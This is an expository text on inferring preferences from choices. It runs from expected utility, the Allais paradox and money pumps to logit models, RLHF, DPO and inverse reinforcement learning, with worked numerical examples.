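The doctor can now work out her ranking of gambles he never asked about. Suppose a new drug gives her an even chance of a cure or no change. Independence lets him replace "no change" with the gamble she considers equally good, a 0.7 chance of a cure. The drug is then as good to her as an operation with a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 chance of a cure, so she should prefer it to an operation with a 0.8 chance. The proof of the theorem uses the same step to reduce every lottery to a chance of the best outcome, and the lottery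 with the larger chance is preferred.

As with Ana's lunches, the zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. The scale doesn't show how strongly the patient feels about the outcomes. Someone who is indifferent between £40 and an even chance of £100 or nothing may care less about each further pound, or she may dislike taking risks. The theory gives £40 a utility of 0.5 in both cases. It also doesn't allow comparisons between people. Two patients who both answer 0.7 have each placed their pain between their own best and worst outcomes, and one of them may have far more at stake.

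Expected utility also restricts purchases more than GARP does. In the Dutch experiment, where the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, a participant who always spent nine-tenths of her budget on the left-hand account would satisfy GARP. But when money in that account was slightly more expensive, she would still hold more money there than in the other account. She could have swapped the two amounts, faced the same odds and had some of her budget left over. Echenique shows that the tests for expected utility all build on the inverse relation between prices and quantities that this participant violates. If the probabilities are known but unequal, the observer divides each price by its probability before comparing.

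### When the probabilities are unknown

Outside the laboratory, people mostly have to judge the odds for themselves. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage extended the theorem to such choices. He considered acts, which assign a consequence to each possible state of the world. Carrying an umbrella, for example, means staying dry if it rains and having carried it for nothing if it doesn't. His best-known axiom holds that if two acts have the same consequence whenever it rains, that shared consequence should not affect which of them a person prefers. If she ranks all acts in line with his axioms, she ranks them by expected utility, and her preferences alone determine both the probabilities and the utility function, except for the utility function's zero and unit.

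Savage needed her ranking of every conceivable act, which no observer has. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, found the condition that a finite list of purchases must satisfy if she is averse to risk. Suppose an experimenter sells tokens that pay £1 each if it rains tomorrow, and others that pay £1 each if it stays dry:

| | Rain token | Dry token | Budget | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
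| Morning | 2 points | 1 point | 10 points | 4 rain, 2 dry |
| Afternoon | 1 point | 2 points | 23 points | 5 rain, 9 dry |

These purchases satisfy GARP, because the afternoon's tokens would have cost 19 points in the morning, more than she had. But in the morning she chose to have more money if it rains, although rain tokens cost twice as much as dry tokens. If she is averse to risk, an extra pound is worth no more to her in rain, when she will already have more money, than in dry weather, so she must think rain at least twice as likely. In the afternoon she chose to have more money if it stays dry, although dry tokens then cost twice as much, so she must think dry weather at least twice as likely as rain. If she learned nothing about the weather in between, no single belief fits both purchases.

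The general axiom applies to lists of paired payoffs in which the left payoff is always larger, and each state and each purchase appears on the left as often as on the right. For every such list, if you divide the price of the left payoff by the price of the right one in each pair, the product of these ratios must be no more than 1. Here the pairs are 4 rain with 2 dry in the morning and 9 dry with 5 rain in the afternoon, and the product is 2 × 2 = 4, which violates the axiom. As Andrews notes, a computer can check all the lists at once by solving a linear program.

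*Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2019) tested subjective expected utility in a laboratory and with a survey panel, and found the same results in these very different groups. The severity of people's violations was correlated with financial literacy, but not with age or cognitive ability. In the Dutch panel, younger people complied more closely with GARP, so the two tests may not measure quite the same skill.

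### Separating beliefs from values

A person's choice under uncertainty depends on both her beliefs and her values, and an observer often cannot tell how much each contributed. For example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Let r be the probability she assigns to the patient having the disease, M the harm of leaving a sick patient untreated, and F the harm of treating a healthy one. If she maximises expected utility, she treats when rM is at least (1−r)F, or equivalently when M/F is at least (1−r)/r.

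Suppose the observer sees the doctor treat the patient. If she believed the risk of disease was 0.2, she must weigh a missed case at least 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as heavily as a false alarm. If she believed it was 0.5, she must weigh a missed case at least as heavily as a false alarm. Her decision is consistent with either combination of belief and weights.

The difference matters once someone acts on the inferred values with better information. If a new test puts the risk at 0.3, a doctor with a ratio of 4 would still treat, while a doctor with a ratio of 1 would not. An assistant that had learned the wrong ratio would make the wrong recommendation, even though it had predicted all her past decisions correctly. The same confound arises when an observer tries to infer a language model's values from its decisions.

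To separate the two, the observer needs independent evidence about her beliefs. He could ask her to estimate the risk, though she may not act on the number she gives. He could also show her cases with known risks and find the risk at which she starts to treat. If she starts at 0.2, her ratio is exactly 4.

Savage's theorem recovers a single set of probabilities from preferences, but only by assuming that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Suppose the shopper's roof leaks, so that money is worth twice as much to her when it rains, and she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. She will buy the same tokens as someone with a sound roof who thinks the chance of rain is two-thirds. Echenique and Saito also have a version of their test that lets utility vary with the state, but passing it does not show whether a shopper has a leaking roof or a higher estimate of the chance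 of rain.

### The Allais paradox

Many people violate the independence axiom even when they know all the probabilities, as the French economist Maurice Allais pointed out in 1953. In the common-ratio version of his paradox, someone offered £3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of £4,000 often takes the certain £3,000. Offered a 25% chance of £3,000 or a 20% chance of £4,000, the same person often chooses the chance of £4,000.

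No utility function fits both choices. If nothing has a utility of 0 and £4,000 has a utility of 1, choosing a certain £3,000 over an 80% chance of £4,000 means that the utility of £3,000 is above 0.8. Choosing a 20% chance of £4,000 over a 25% chance of £3,000 means that it is below 0.8. The second pair of options is the first pair with a three-in-four chance of getting nothing mixed into both. Under the independence axiom, mixing the same thing into both options should not change which one she prefers.

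This is a problem for standard gambles, which always compare a certain outcome with a risky one. If people give certainty extra weight, their answers will make the certain outcome look better than their choices between two gambles would.

One defence of expected utility is that winning nothing after turning down a certain £3,000 comes with regret, so it is a worse outcome than winning nothing in a gamble that would probably have failed. Treating these as different outcomes makes the choices consistent, but if the observer may redescribe outcomes whenever a choice fails to fit, expected utility no longer rules anything out.

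People also tend to prefer known odds to unknown ones. Someone may prefer betting on red from a bag with 50 red and 50 black balls to betting on red from a bag with an unknown mixture, and feel the same way about black. These preferences imply that each colour has a chance below a half in the unknown bag, but the two chances must add up to one. In the leading alternative theory, according to Echenique, people consider a set of possible probabilities and judge each option by whichever is worst for it. Andrews suggests that some people might want an AI system to be this cautious when it faces real uncertainty, so breaking the axioms is not always a fault.

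### Does breaking the axioms cost anything?

The usual argument for treating expected utility as a norm is that people who violate it can lose money and get nothing in return. For beliefs, the argument is simple. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for one worth £1 if it does not. She has then spent £1.20 on two tickets that together always pay £1. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that some set of bets can guarantee her a loss if and only if her numbers break the rules of probability.

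To exploit her preferences, a dealer can use the Allais choices. He gives her a ticket with a 25% chance of winning £3,000 in a draw. She would rather have a 20% chance of £4,000, so she pays him £1 to replace the £3,000 prize with an 80% chance of £4,000. If the ticket wins, she prefers a certain £3,000 to that gamble, so she pays another £1 to change back and ends up £2 worse off than if she had kept the original ticket. If the ticket loses, she is £1 worse off.

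She can avoid this by looking ahead. If she foresees that she would change back, she can decline the first trade because it gains her nothing. She could also make the first trade and stick to her plan when the draw succeeds, which gives her the 20% chance of £4,000 that she wanted. Defenders of the axiom object that refusing to change back means acting against her preference at that moment. Whether that is irrational depends on whether she should judge each choice on its own or as part of a plan. The threat of losing money does not settle this, because sticking to the plan protects her from the dealer.

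Completeness is even harder to defend in this way. Suppose Ana has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, an extra £500 a year in Lisbon would make her prefer Lisbon. If it doesn't, her preferences are incomplete. An employment agent might then persuade her to give up Lisbon with the extra £500 for Oslo, and later to give up Oslo for Lisbon without it. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up £500 a year worse off than when she started.

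She can prevent this by never accepting an option that ranks below one she has already turned down. If she gives up the better Lisbon offer for Oslo, she will then refuse the worse Lisbon offer. She never has to decide whether she prefers Lisbon or Oslo. She does have to remember what she has turned down, but an agent that remembers can keep incomplete preferences without being exploited in this way. Even if the threat of exploitation did justify every axiom, an agent could satisfy them all and still have terrible beliefs and aims, as Andrews points out.

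If Ana's preferences are incomplete, an observer can try to recover a set of utility functions instead of one, and conclude that she prefers one job to another only if every function in the set gives the first job a higher utility. Some gaps in her preferences would close if she thought harder or learned more about the jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these from gaps that she could fill in several ways and from gaps that she could not fill at all. If she is forced to choose between Lisbon and Oslo, she will pick one in every case, and the observer can't tell from her choice whether she had a preference.

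Ana's rule against exploitation makes her choices even harder to interpret. If she has turned down the better Lisbon offer, she will choose Oslo over the worse one, but if she never had the better offer, she may choose the worse one over Oslo. An observer who saw only the final pair of options would record a reversal, even though her preferences had not changed.

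## Learning a reward from noisy comparisons

GARP treats every choice as exact, but people who face the same pair repeatedly often vary their answers, especially when they like the two options about equally. Random utility models allow for this by adding a random part to the chooser's fixed utility for each option. She picks whichever option has the higher total at that moment. How often Ana picks soup over salad is then evidence of how much more she likes the soup.

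The American psychologist Louis Thurstone developed the idea in the 1920s, assuming normally distributed noise. In 1959 Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, derived a simpler rule from an axiom about the odds of choosing one option over another. The economist Daniel McFadden made that rule a practical tool for forecasting demand. Before the San Francisco area's BART trains began running, he used data on existing trips to predict how many people would ride them. AI developers use the same rule to turn people's judgements into rewards.

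### From a utility gap to a probability

Let d be the fixed utility of soup minus the fixed utility of salad. Ana takes the soup if its noise plus d exceeds the salad's noise. Suppose both noise terms are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). For any given soup noise x, the soup wins if the salad's noise is below x + d. Averaging over x, and writing t for e⁻ˣ, gives

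P(soup) = ∫₀^∞ e⁻ᵗ · exp(−t·e⁻ᵈ) dt = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

This is the logit rule. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model when the options come in pairs, and often write the right-hand side as σ(d). A utility gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing each option, and a gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better one.

If Ana's noise halves, the same gap of 1 is twice as large relative to the noise, and she picks the better option 88% of the time. She would pick it just as often with the original noise and a gap of 2. No number of observed choices can distinguish these two cases, so the scale of her utility is not identified from her choices alone. Researchers set the scale by convention, usually by giving the noise a standard size. The zero point of her utility is also arbitrary.

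Choice frequencies give a different cardinal scale for utility from the one gambles gave. It measures how reliably a person chooses one option over another, which need not match how much the difference matters to her. If she takes £10 over £9.99 every time, the utility gap between them is infinite on this scale, though a penny hardly matters to her. The gap is near zero when she is torn between two careers, even though the decision may shape her life.

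The choice of noise distribution has a smaller effect. Normal noise gives Thurstone's model instead of the logit rule, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) sets out. With the same spread of noise and a gap of 1, the better option wins 71% of the time under Thurstone's model and 73% under the logit rule. The two models differ more, in relative terms, on rare upsets. At a gap of 5, the worse option wins about 0.3% of the time under Thurstone's model and 0.7% under the logit rule.

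### The red bus and the blue bus

With three or more options, the logit rule assigns each option a choice probability proportional to e raised to its utility. The odds between any two options therefore depend only on their utilities, not on what else is on offer. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a standard example shows how it fails.

A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour:

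| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blue bus | 50% | 50% | – |
| Logit forecast | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Sensible forecast | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The logit rule keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at one to one, so it predicts that a second bus, different only in color, will take a third of the commuter's trips. The error comes from assuming that the noise is independent. On a morning when she feels like taking a bus, she feels like taking either one, so their noise terms should be correlated. Economists have since developed nested and mixed logit models, which let similar options share part of their noise.

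The same problem can arise when an AI developer asks people to pick the best of several answers. If two answers are near copies, they split the votes of everyone who likes that kind of answer, and the fitted model underrates both. Showing answers in pairs avoids the split, but the rule still strongly restricts the odds. If people choose answer A over B three times out of four (odds of 3 to 1) and B over C two times out of three (2 to 1), the rule implies odds of 6 to 1 for A over C.

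### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the logit rule to training AI systems. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) credits Paul Christiano and colleagues with showing in 2017 that comparisons could train a system without an explicit reward function. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard version for language models in 2022. Developers first train a starting model to imitate good answers that people have written.

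People then compare answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other suggests saying that he was busy and the professor will have to deal with it. A rater picks the first. The dataset records the question, the winner and the loser, but not how strongly the rater preferred the winner.

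Next, the developers fit a reward model r. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the probability of one recorded judgement is σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The developers adjust r to make the whole set of judgements as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

An economist would recognise this as a binary logit, as Rawat notes. If A beat B in three comparisons out of four, and no other data affected the two scores, the best fit would set σ(d) to 3/4, making the gap d equal to log 3, or about 1.1. In practice the reward model is a large neural network that takes the question and the answer as input, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

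In the last step, the developers train the language model to produce answers with higher rewards. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the reward model is unreliable for answers unlike the ones people judged, and a system under pressure to score well will find answers that it overrates. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y and π(y) for the probability after training. The training maximises the average of

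r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

over the answers the system gives. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets how heavily it counts.

The best π has a simple form. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

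π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives a tactful answer 20% of the time and a blunt one 80% of the time, and the tactful answer's reward is higher by 1. With β at 0.5, the odds of tact rise by a factor of e², from 1 to 4 to about 1.85 to 1, so the trained system is tactful 65% of the time. With β at 0.1, it is almost always tactful.

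Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The scale of the rewards, which the raters' choices could not identify, therefore affects how far training moves the system. The raters' judgements do not determine whether 65% or nearly 100% is the right amount of tact, so the developer picks a β that gives good results.

### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is expensive and complicated. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model, which they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They solved the formula for the best system for the reward instead:

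r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z.

Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible answer to the question. But Z is the same for two answers to the same question, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards:

r(y) − r(y′) = β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β·log(π(y′)/π₀(y′)).

In the tact example, the trained system's probabilities give a gap of 0.5 × [log(0.65/0.2) − log(0.35/0.8)], which is 1, the correct value. The Bradley–Terry rule needs only this gap, so DPO substitutes the right-hand side for it in the reward model's loss and adjusts the language model itself to make the judgements as probable as possible. Training raises the probability of winning answers relative to losing ones, measured against the starting model, without the system having to generate answers during training.

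The rewards that DPO implies can mislead when compared across questions. In Rawat's example of keeping or replacing an engine, the true reward for keeping it is 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and the reward for replacing it is −0.5 at both. The recovered rewards for keeping it are 0.24 and 0.30, which makes keeping the engine look better at high mileage. The gap between keeping and replacing is still correct at each mileage (1.5 and 0.7). A reward model fitted to comparisons within a question has the same limitation, so a recipe that scores higher than tax advice is not necessarily the better answer.

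DPO and RLHF would give the same result if the comparisons covered every answer well, but they can differ badly when coverage is poor. Zeng and colleagues show this with three possible answers. The starting model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third, and people prefer the first to the second. DPO reaches its minimum loss as soon as the second answer has a probability of zero, even if most of the probability has gone to the third answer, which nobody has judged. RLHF rules this out because its penalty is infinite for giving an answer that the starting model never gives.

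Zeng and colleagues also report a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, compared the two systems' answers on a set of dialogues. The system trained with reinforcement learning won 42% of the time, the DPO system won 30%, and the rest were ties. In Rawat's simulation of a worker choosing among jobs, DPO levelled off at about 95% of the best achievable value. A neural reward model came within 0.1% of the best, though it needed up to 5,000 comparisons. Part of its advantage came from the simulation's exact model of how jobs begin and end, which let a planner work out good decisions in situations the comparisons rarely covered. Developers of language models seldom have a comparable model.

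### Where human comparisons still matter

Rawat still calls RLHF the predominant method of aligning language models, but people no longer supply all of the feedback. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and revises its own answers against a short list of written principles. The AI's comparisons then replace human judgements of what is harmful. A year later, Harrison Lee and colleagues had an off-the-shelf language model label pairs of answers, and reported results comparable to those from human labels for summaries and dialogue. These methods still use the same formula to learn a reward from comparisons. But Rawat points out that the learned preferences then come from the developer's principles or the labelling model's training rather than from a sample of people.

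For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without comparisons, because a program can check whether an answer is right. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was trained largely this way. In one reproduction, an answer in the right format earned 1 point and a correct answer earned 2, while a missing or unreadable answer lost 2. According to Zeng and colleagues, a version trained only on such rules wrote poorly and mixed languages within an answer. DeepSeek therefore used checkable rewards early in training and finished with demonstrations and preference training, which could reward qualities the checker did not measure.

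People also compare finished systems. On the website LM Arena, visitors vote between answers from two language models, and the site ranks them by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, as *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes. A language model trained without any human comparisons can still be ranked this way.

### Choices that go in circles

When people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, fitting it to enough choices recovers their true utilities, up to an additive constant. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites many proofs of this result. If the model is wrong, more data may not help. In Rawat's job simulation, a model that ignored differences in commuting, flexibility and security stayed at 91% of the best value no matter how many comparisons it received.

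One assumption is that each answer has a single utility. Suppose a rater compares three answers on accuracy, brevity and tact, and picks whichever wins on two of the three:

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Tact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | worst | best | middle |
| C | middle | worst | best |

Suppose an annotator always picks B over A, C over B, and A over C. If she judges each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair, so it represents her consistent choices as random noise. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), human preferences do show such cycles when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

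Comparisons can be inconsistent without forming a clear cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, any model in which the probability depends only on the utility gap implies that A beats C at least 70% of the time. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested it on choices made by language models, including their answers to moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The violations were larger than sampling noise could explain, even after controls for the order and labelling of the options, and a model with several underlying rankings predicted the choices better than one with a single ranking. The experiment did not test human raters, but its results give developers who replace them with language models a reason for caution.

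Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, does not rely on a single utility function. The developers fit a model that takes two answers and predicts how often the first would win, and these predictions need not come from scores. They then look for a system that no rival system could beat more than half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two systems compete for the rater's vote. For the three answers in the table, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time, ignoring the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Any answer a rival gives then wins, loses and ties equally often.

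Zeng and colleagues report that, in summarising text, a system trained like this won 59.8% of comparisons against an RLHF version of the same model. The method is harder to run, because training has to find an equilibrium between two competing models rather than maximise a single reward. It is also unclear whether someone with circular preferences wants an even mixture of answers. Nash learning can represent her judgements accurately, but it does not show which of the three answers would serve her best. Cycles can also appear when developers pool judgements from raters who disagree, even if each rater is consistent.

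### Judging part of a journey

A rater may see only part of what a system does, such as a few seconds of a robot's movements. The usual formula adds up the rewards within each clip and applies the logit rule to the two totals, which assumes that the rater ignores what the clip will lead to. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. One clip ends just before the crash, while in the other the car escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, yet most people would prefer the second.

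Knox and colleagues suggested that people judge by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step and gains 50 on arrival. In the first clip it takes two steps towards its destination, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the usual formula predicts a 50% chance that a rater prefers either one. The first clip has no regret, while the second has a regret of 4, because the van has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Applying the logit rule to regret gives a 98% chance that the rater prefers the first clip.

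To compare the formulas, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a delivery game like this one and collected 1,812 judgements from 50 of them. Regret predicted the judgements better than the usual formula did, and rewards learned with it produced better driving. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the usual formula, which without that batch led to driving worse than random moves.

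The usual formula has another problem that more data would not fix. If two clips are equally long, adding 2 points to the reward for every step raises both totals equally, so the predicted judgements stay the same. But the addition could turn a van's loss of 1 point per step into a gain of 1, and the van may then do best by never arriving. Knox and colleagues proved that an observer with unlimited judgements based on regret could recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one.

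Judging by regret also changes how a rater compares gambles. Suppose a risky action has an even chance of losing 10 points or winning a prize, while a safe action leaves the score unchanged. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 points, but worse if it is 9. A rater who compares only outcomes, without noise, ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so her judgements never show which action is better. They give only an ordinal utility, but choosing between the actions requires a cardinal one. If she judges by regret, she favours the risky action when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses.

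On the other hand, regret requires raters to recognise the best action, and in a difficult task they may not be able to. Knox and colleagues deliberately used a map on which people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route, and the regret formula still did better. For a language model that gives a single answer, the formulas are largely the same. The difference matters more when raters judge a few steps of a long task, such as an AI agent's work on a piece of software. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if developers apply the usual formula to judgements that actually reflect regret. The developers then learn a score for how an action compares with the best one available, but treat it as the reward.

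### Questions that change the answer

Fitting a reward also assumes that the rater has stable preferences, which the rating screen records without changing. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether the screen affects the answers. They taught all participants the same scoring rules for a delivery game, which defined good driving, and then randomly assigned them to different ways of giving judgements.

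In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's total reward, 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. The first two groups weren't told to use the numbers, but each group's judgements fitted the quantity it saw better than the control group's did. Training people to judge by one quantity or the other also worked, in groups of ten. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some cases.

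So raters with the same goal can make different judgements, depending on what they see and how they have learned to compare. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. They conclude that human feedback is more like a survey response than a direct observation of preference.

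Their remedy is to keep the formula and design the questions and training so that raters follow it. This is reasonable for the delivery game, because the researchers know the true scoring rules and can check whether the learned reward improves. It usually did when raters were suitably trained to judge by regret. Training raters to judge by total reward also made their judgements fit the formula better, but those judgements still led to comparatively poor driving. Outside a game, a developer would see the better fit but couldn't check the result, and could easily mistake consistent raters for accurate ones.

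### When some comparisons are harder than others

The logit rule gives every comparison the same amount of noise. Suppose a rater compares two short answers whose utilities differ by 1, and she picks the better one 73% of the time. Two long proofs also differ by 1, but they are harder for her to compare, so her noise doubles and she picks the better one only 62% of the time. The fitted utilities of the proofs therefore differ by only 0.5. With β held fixed, training then pushes the system less strongly towards good proofs than towards good short answers, although she values the two improvements equally.

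The delivery experiments offer indirect evidence that harder judgements are noisier. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained some people to judge by total reward and others by regret in the delivery game, then had them judge a new game with a spaceship. Judgements by total reward, which is easier to work out, still fitted the total-reward formula better than the control group's did. Judgements by regret fitted the regret formula no better than the control group's, and people in that group reported more trouble concentrating. The researchers suspect fatigue, in which case the amount of noise depends on what the rater has to work out.

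Some newer reward models relax the assumption. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number, and shows that Bradley–Terry is the special case in which the difference between two scores has logistic noise of a fixed size. Such a model can represent an answer as good on average but hard to judge. It still has to distinguish a small difference in quality from a large amount of noise, and a list of winners and losers contains little information for doing so.

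*ResponseRank* (2025) also uses the time a rater takes to decide. People tend to choose quickly when one option is much better, so a fast choice suggests a large gap in utility. Earlier methods needed an exact formula linking time to utility. *ResponseRank* uses only the order of the times, and compares them only within groups of similar comparisons. Without this grouping, extra time spent reading long answers would look like indifference between them.

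## Inferring goals from sequences of actions

Most choices, unlike a rater's choice between two answers, affect what a person can do next. A driver who joins a motorway can't leave it before the next exit, and a student who drops mathematics closes off some careers. To infer a goal from choices like these, an observer has to work out how much the person valued each action's later effects as well as its immediate ones.

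In 1987 the American economist John Rust studied a problem of this kind at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Its head of maintenance, Harold Zurcher, decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine. Replacing an engine is expensive, but an old one costs more to maintain and may break down on the road. Rust used the company's records to infer how Zurcher weighed these costs. Economists call this kind of model dynamic discrete choice. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed much the same problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning: given an agent's behaviour, find the reward function it is maximising.

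An observer can predict next month's replacements from Zurcher's habits alone, but knowing his reward helps predict what he would do if circumstances changed. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and at a fairly constant rate, so there is little record of what Danes buy when the tax is low. Economists estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then calculated what they would do under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

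### The shared recursion

Both fields describe a person who moves between states. A state s covers everything relevant about the current situation, such as an engine's mileage. Taking action a brings an immediate reward r(s,a) and leads to state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). A reward next month counts for γ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of an action is then

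Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·Σ p(s′|s,a)·V(s′),

and the value of a state is the log-sum-exp of its action values:

V(s) = σ·log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ).

The first equation adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the action leads. The second gives the value of a state before the random part of each action's appeal is known, and σ sets the size of that randomness. If σ is 1, two actions worth 10 each make a state worth about 10.7, because the person can take whichever looks better at the time. Actions worth 10 and 5 make it worth only 10.007, because the worse one will rarely be chosen. As σ shrinks to zero, the value of the state approaches the value of its best action.

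Each equation depends on the other, so a computer starts with a guess at V and applies both equations repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. The person's choices then follow the logit rule with Q in place of utility, so she takes action a with probability exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/σ).

Economists and computer scientists both arrived at these equations but explained the randomness differently. In Rust's model, the manager always takes the best action, but his choices look random to the researcher because he knows things the researcher does not, such as that an engine has started to rattle. Ng and Russell originally looked for the reward under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by the widest margin. Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor. From 2008 they developed a method that starts with averages, such as how many miles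 of motorway a driver uses per trip. Many patterns of behaviour fit the same averages, and the method selects the most random of them, to assume as little as possible beyond the data. The solution is the logit rule with the values above, and Rawat and Rust call the two models nearly isomorphic.

To fit the model, a researcher guesses a reward, solves the recursion and compares the predictions with the data. If drivers use motorways more than predicted, she raises the reward for motorways and tries again. Ziebart's team applied this method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back for testing. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

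Zeng and colleagues apply the same idea to the answers people write as examples for a language model. The question is the state, the answer is the action, and the developer looks for the reward that makes the written answers most probable. They acknowledge that their method is limited by its assumption that the writer knew every possible answer. If she never thought of a better answer, the method treats her as having rejected it.

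### Two managers who behave alike

Even unlimited observation of people's actions may not determine their reward function. If people always took the best action, a reward of zero everywhere would fit anything they did, just as total indifference fits any list of purchases. If they instead choose randomly, with better actions more likely, a reward of zero fits only someone who takes every action equally often. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that one number per state still remains undetermined. With 100 states and 3 actions in each, the reward function consists of 300 numbers. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so behaviour supplies only 200 independent numbers.

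Ng and colleagues described this freedom in 1999. Pick any number h(s) for each state, called a potential, and replace the reward with

r(s,a) + γ·Σ p(s′|s,a)·h(s′) − h(s).

The person now gets a bonus for moving to a state with a high potential and loses it on leaving. The recursion then lowers the value of every action in state s, and of the state itself, by h(s). The differences between the action values and the state's value stay the same, so the choice probabilities do too.

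Suppose a new engine becomes worn after a month, and a manager can either keep a worn engine or order a replacement for the following month. Let γ be 0.9 and σ be 1. Here are the rewards of two managers, one who cares about costs and one who likes fitting engines but dislikes running new ones:

| | Thrifty manager | Tinkerer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a new engine for a month | 0 | −10 |
| Keeps a worn engine for a month | −4 | −4 |
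| Replaces a worn engine | −6 | 3 |

The tinkerer's reward is the thrifty manager's, modified by a potential of 10 for having a new engine. He gets 9 extra points for each replacement and loses 10 a month later. That loss is worth 9 points when he decides, so the two cancel. Solving the recursion shows that both managers replace a worn engine about 66% of the time, so no record of their choices could tell them apart.

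If the supplier starts sending worn engines, a manager will have a worn engine next month whatever he does, so only the immediate rewards matter. The thrifty manager then replaces an engine 12% of the time and the tinkerer 99.9% of the time. An AI assistant that had learned the tinkerer's reward by watching the thrifty manager would swap one worn engine for another every month.

An observer can always fit the data perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This describes someone who does things because he likes doing them. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward has the consequences of each action built into it, so it may be wrong wherever those consequences differ.

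In a 2018 experiment, Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. A method whose learned reward had become mixed with the robot's original dynamics failed completely. Fu's method, which learned the reward and the potential as separate parts, let the robot find a new way to crawl. The proof that this method recovers the right reward requires that actions have predictable results and that the reward depends only on the state. The second condition fails even for bus engines, because replacing an engine costs more than keeping it, so the reward also depends on the action.

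### Evidence that narrows the reward

Economists usually deal with the problem by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. If an observer knew that a month with a new engine was worth 0, she could rule out the tinkerer. A 2026 study of people reading serial fiction, which Rawat and Rust also discuss, assumed that giving up on a story was worth nothing from then on. This is plausible for fiction, but for many decisions no action has an obvious value, and a wrong assumption fits the observed behaviour as well as a right one.

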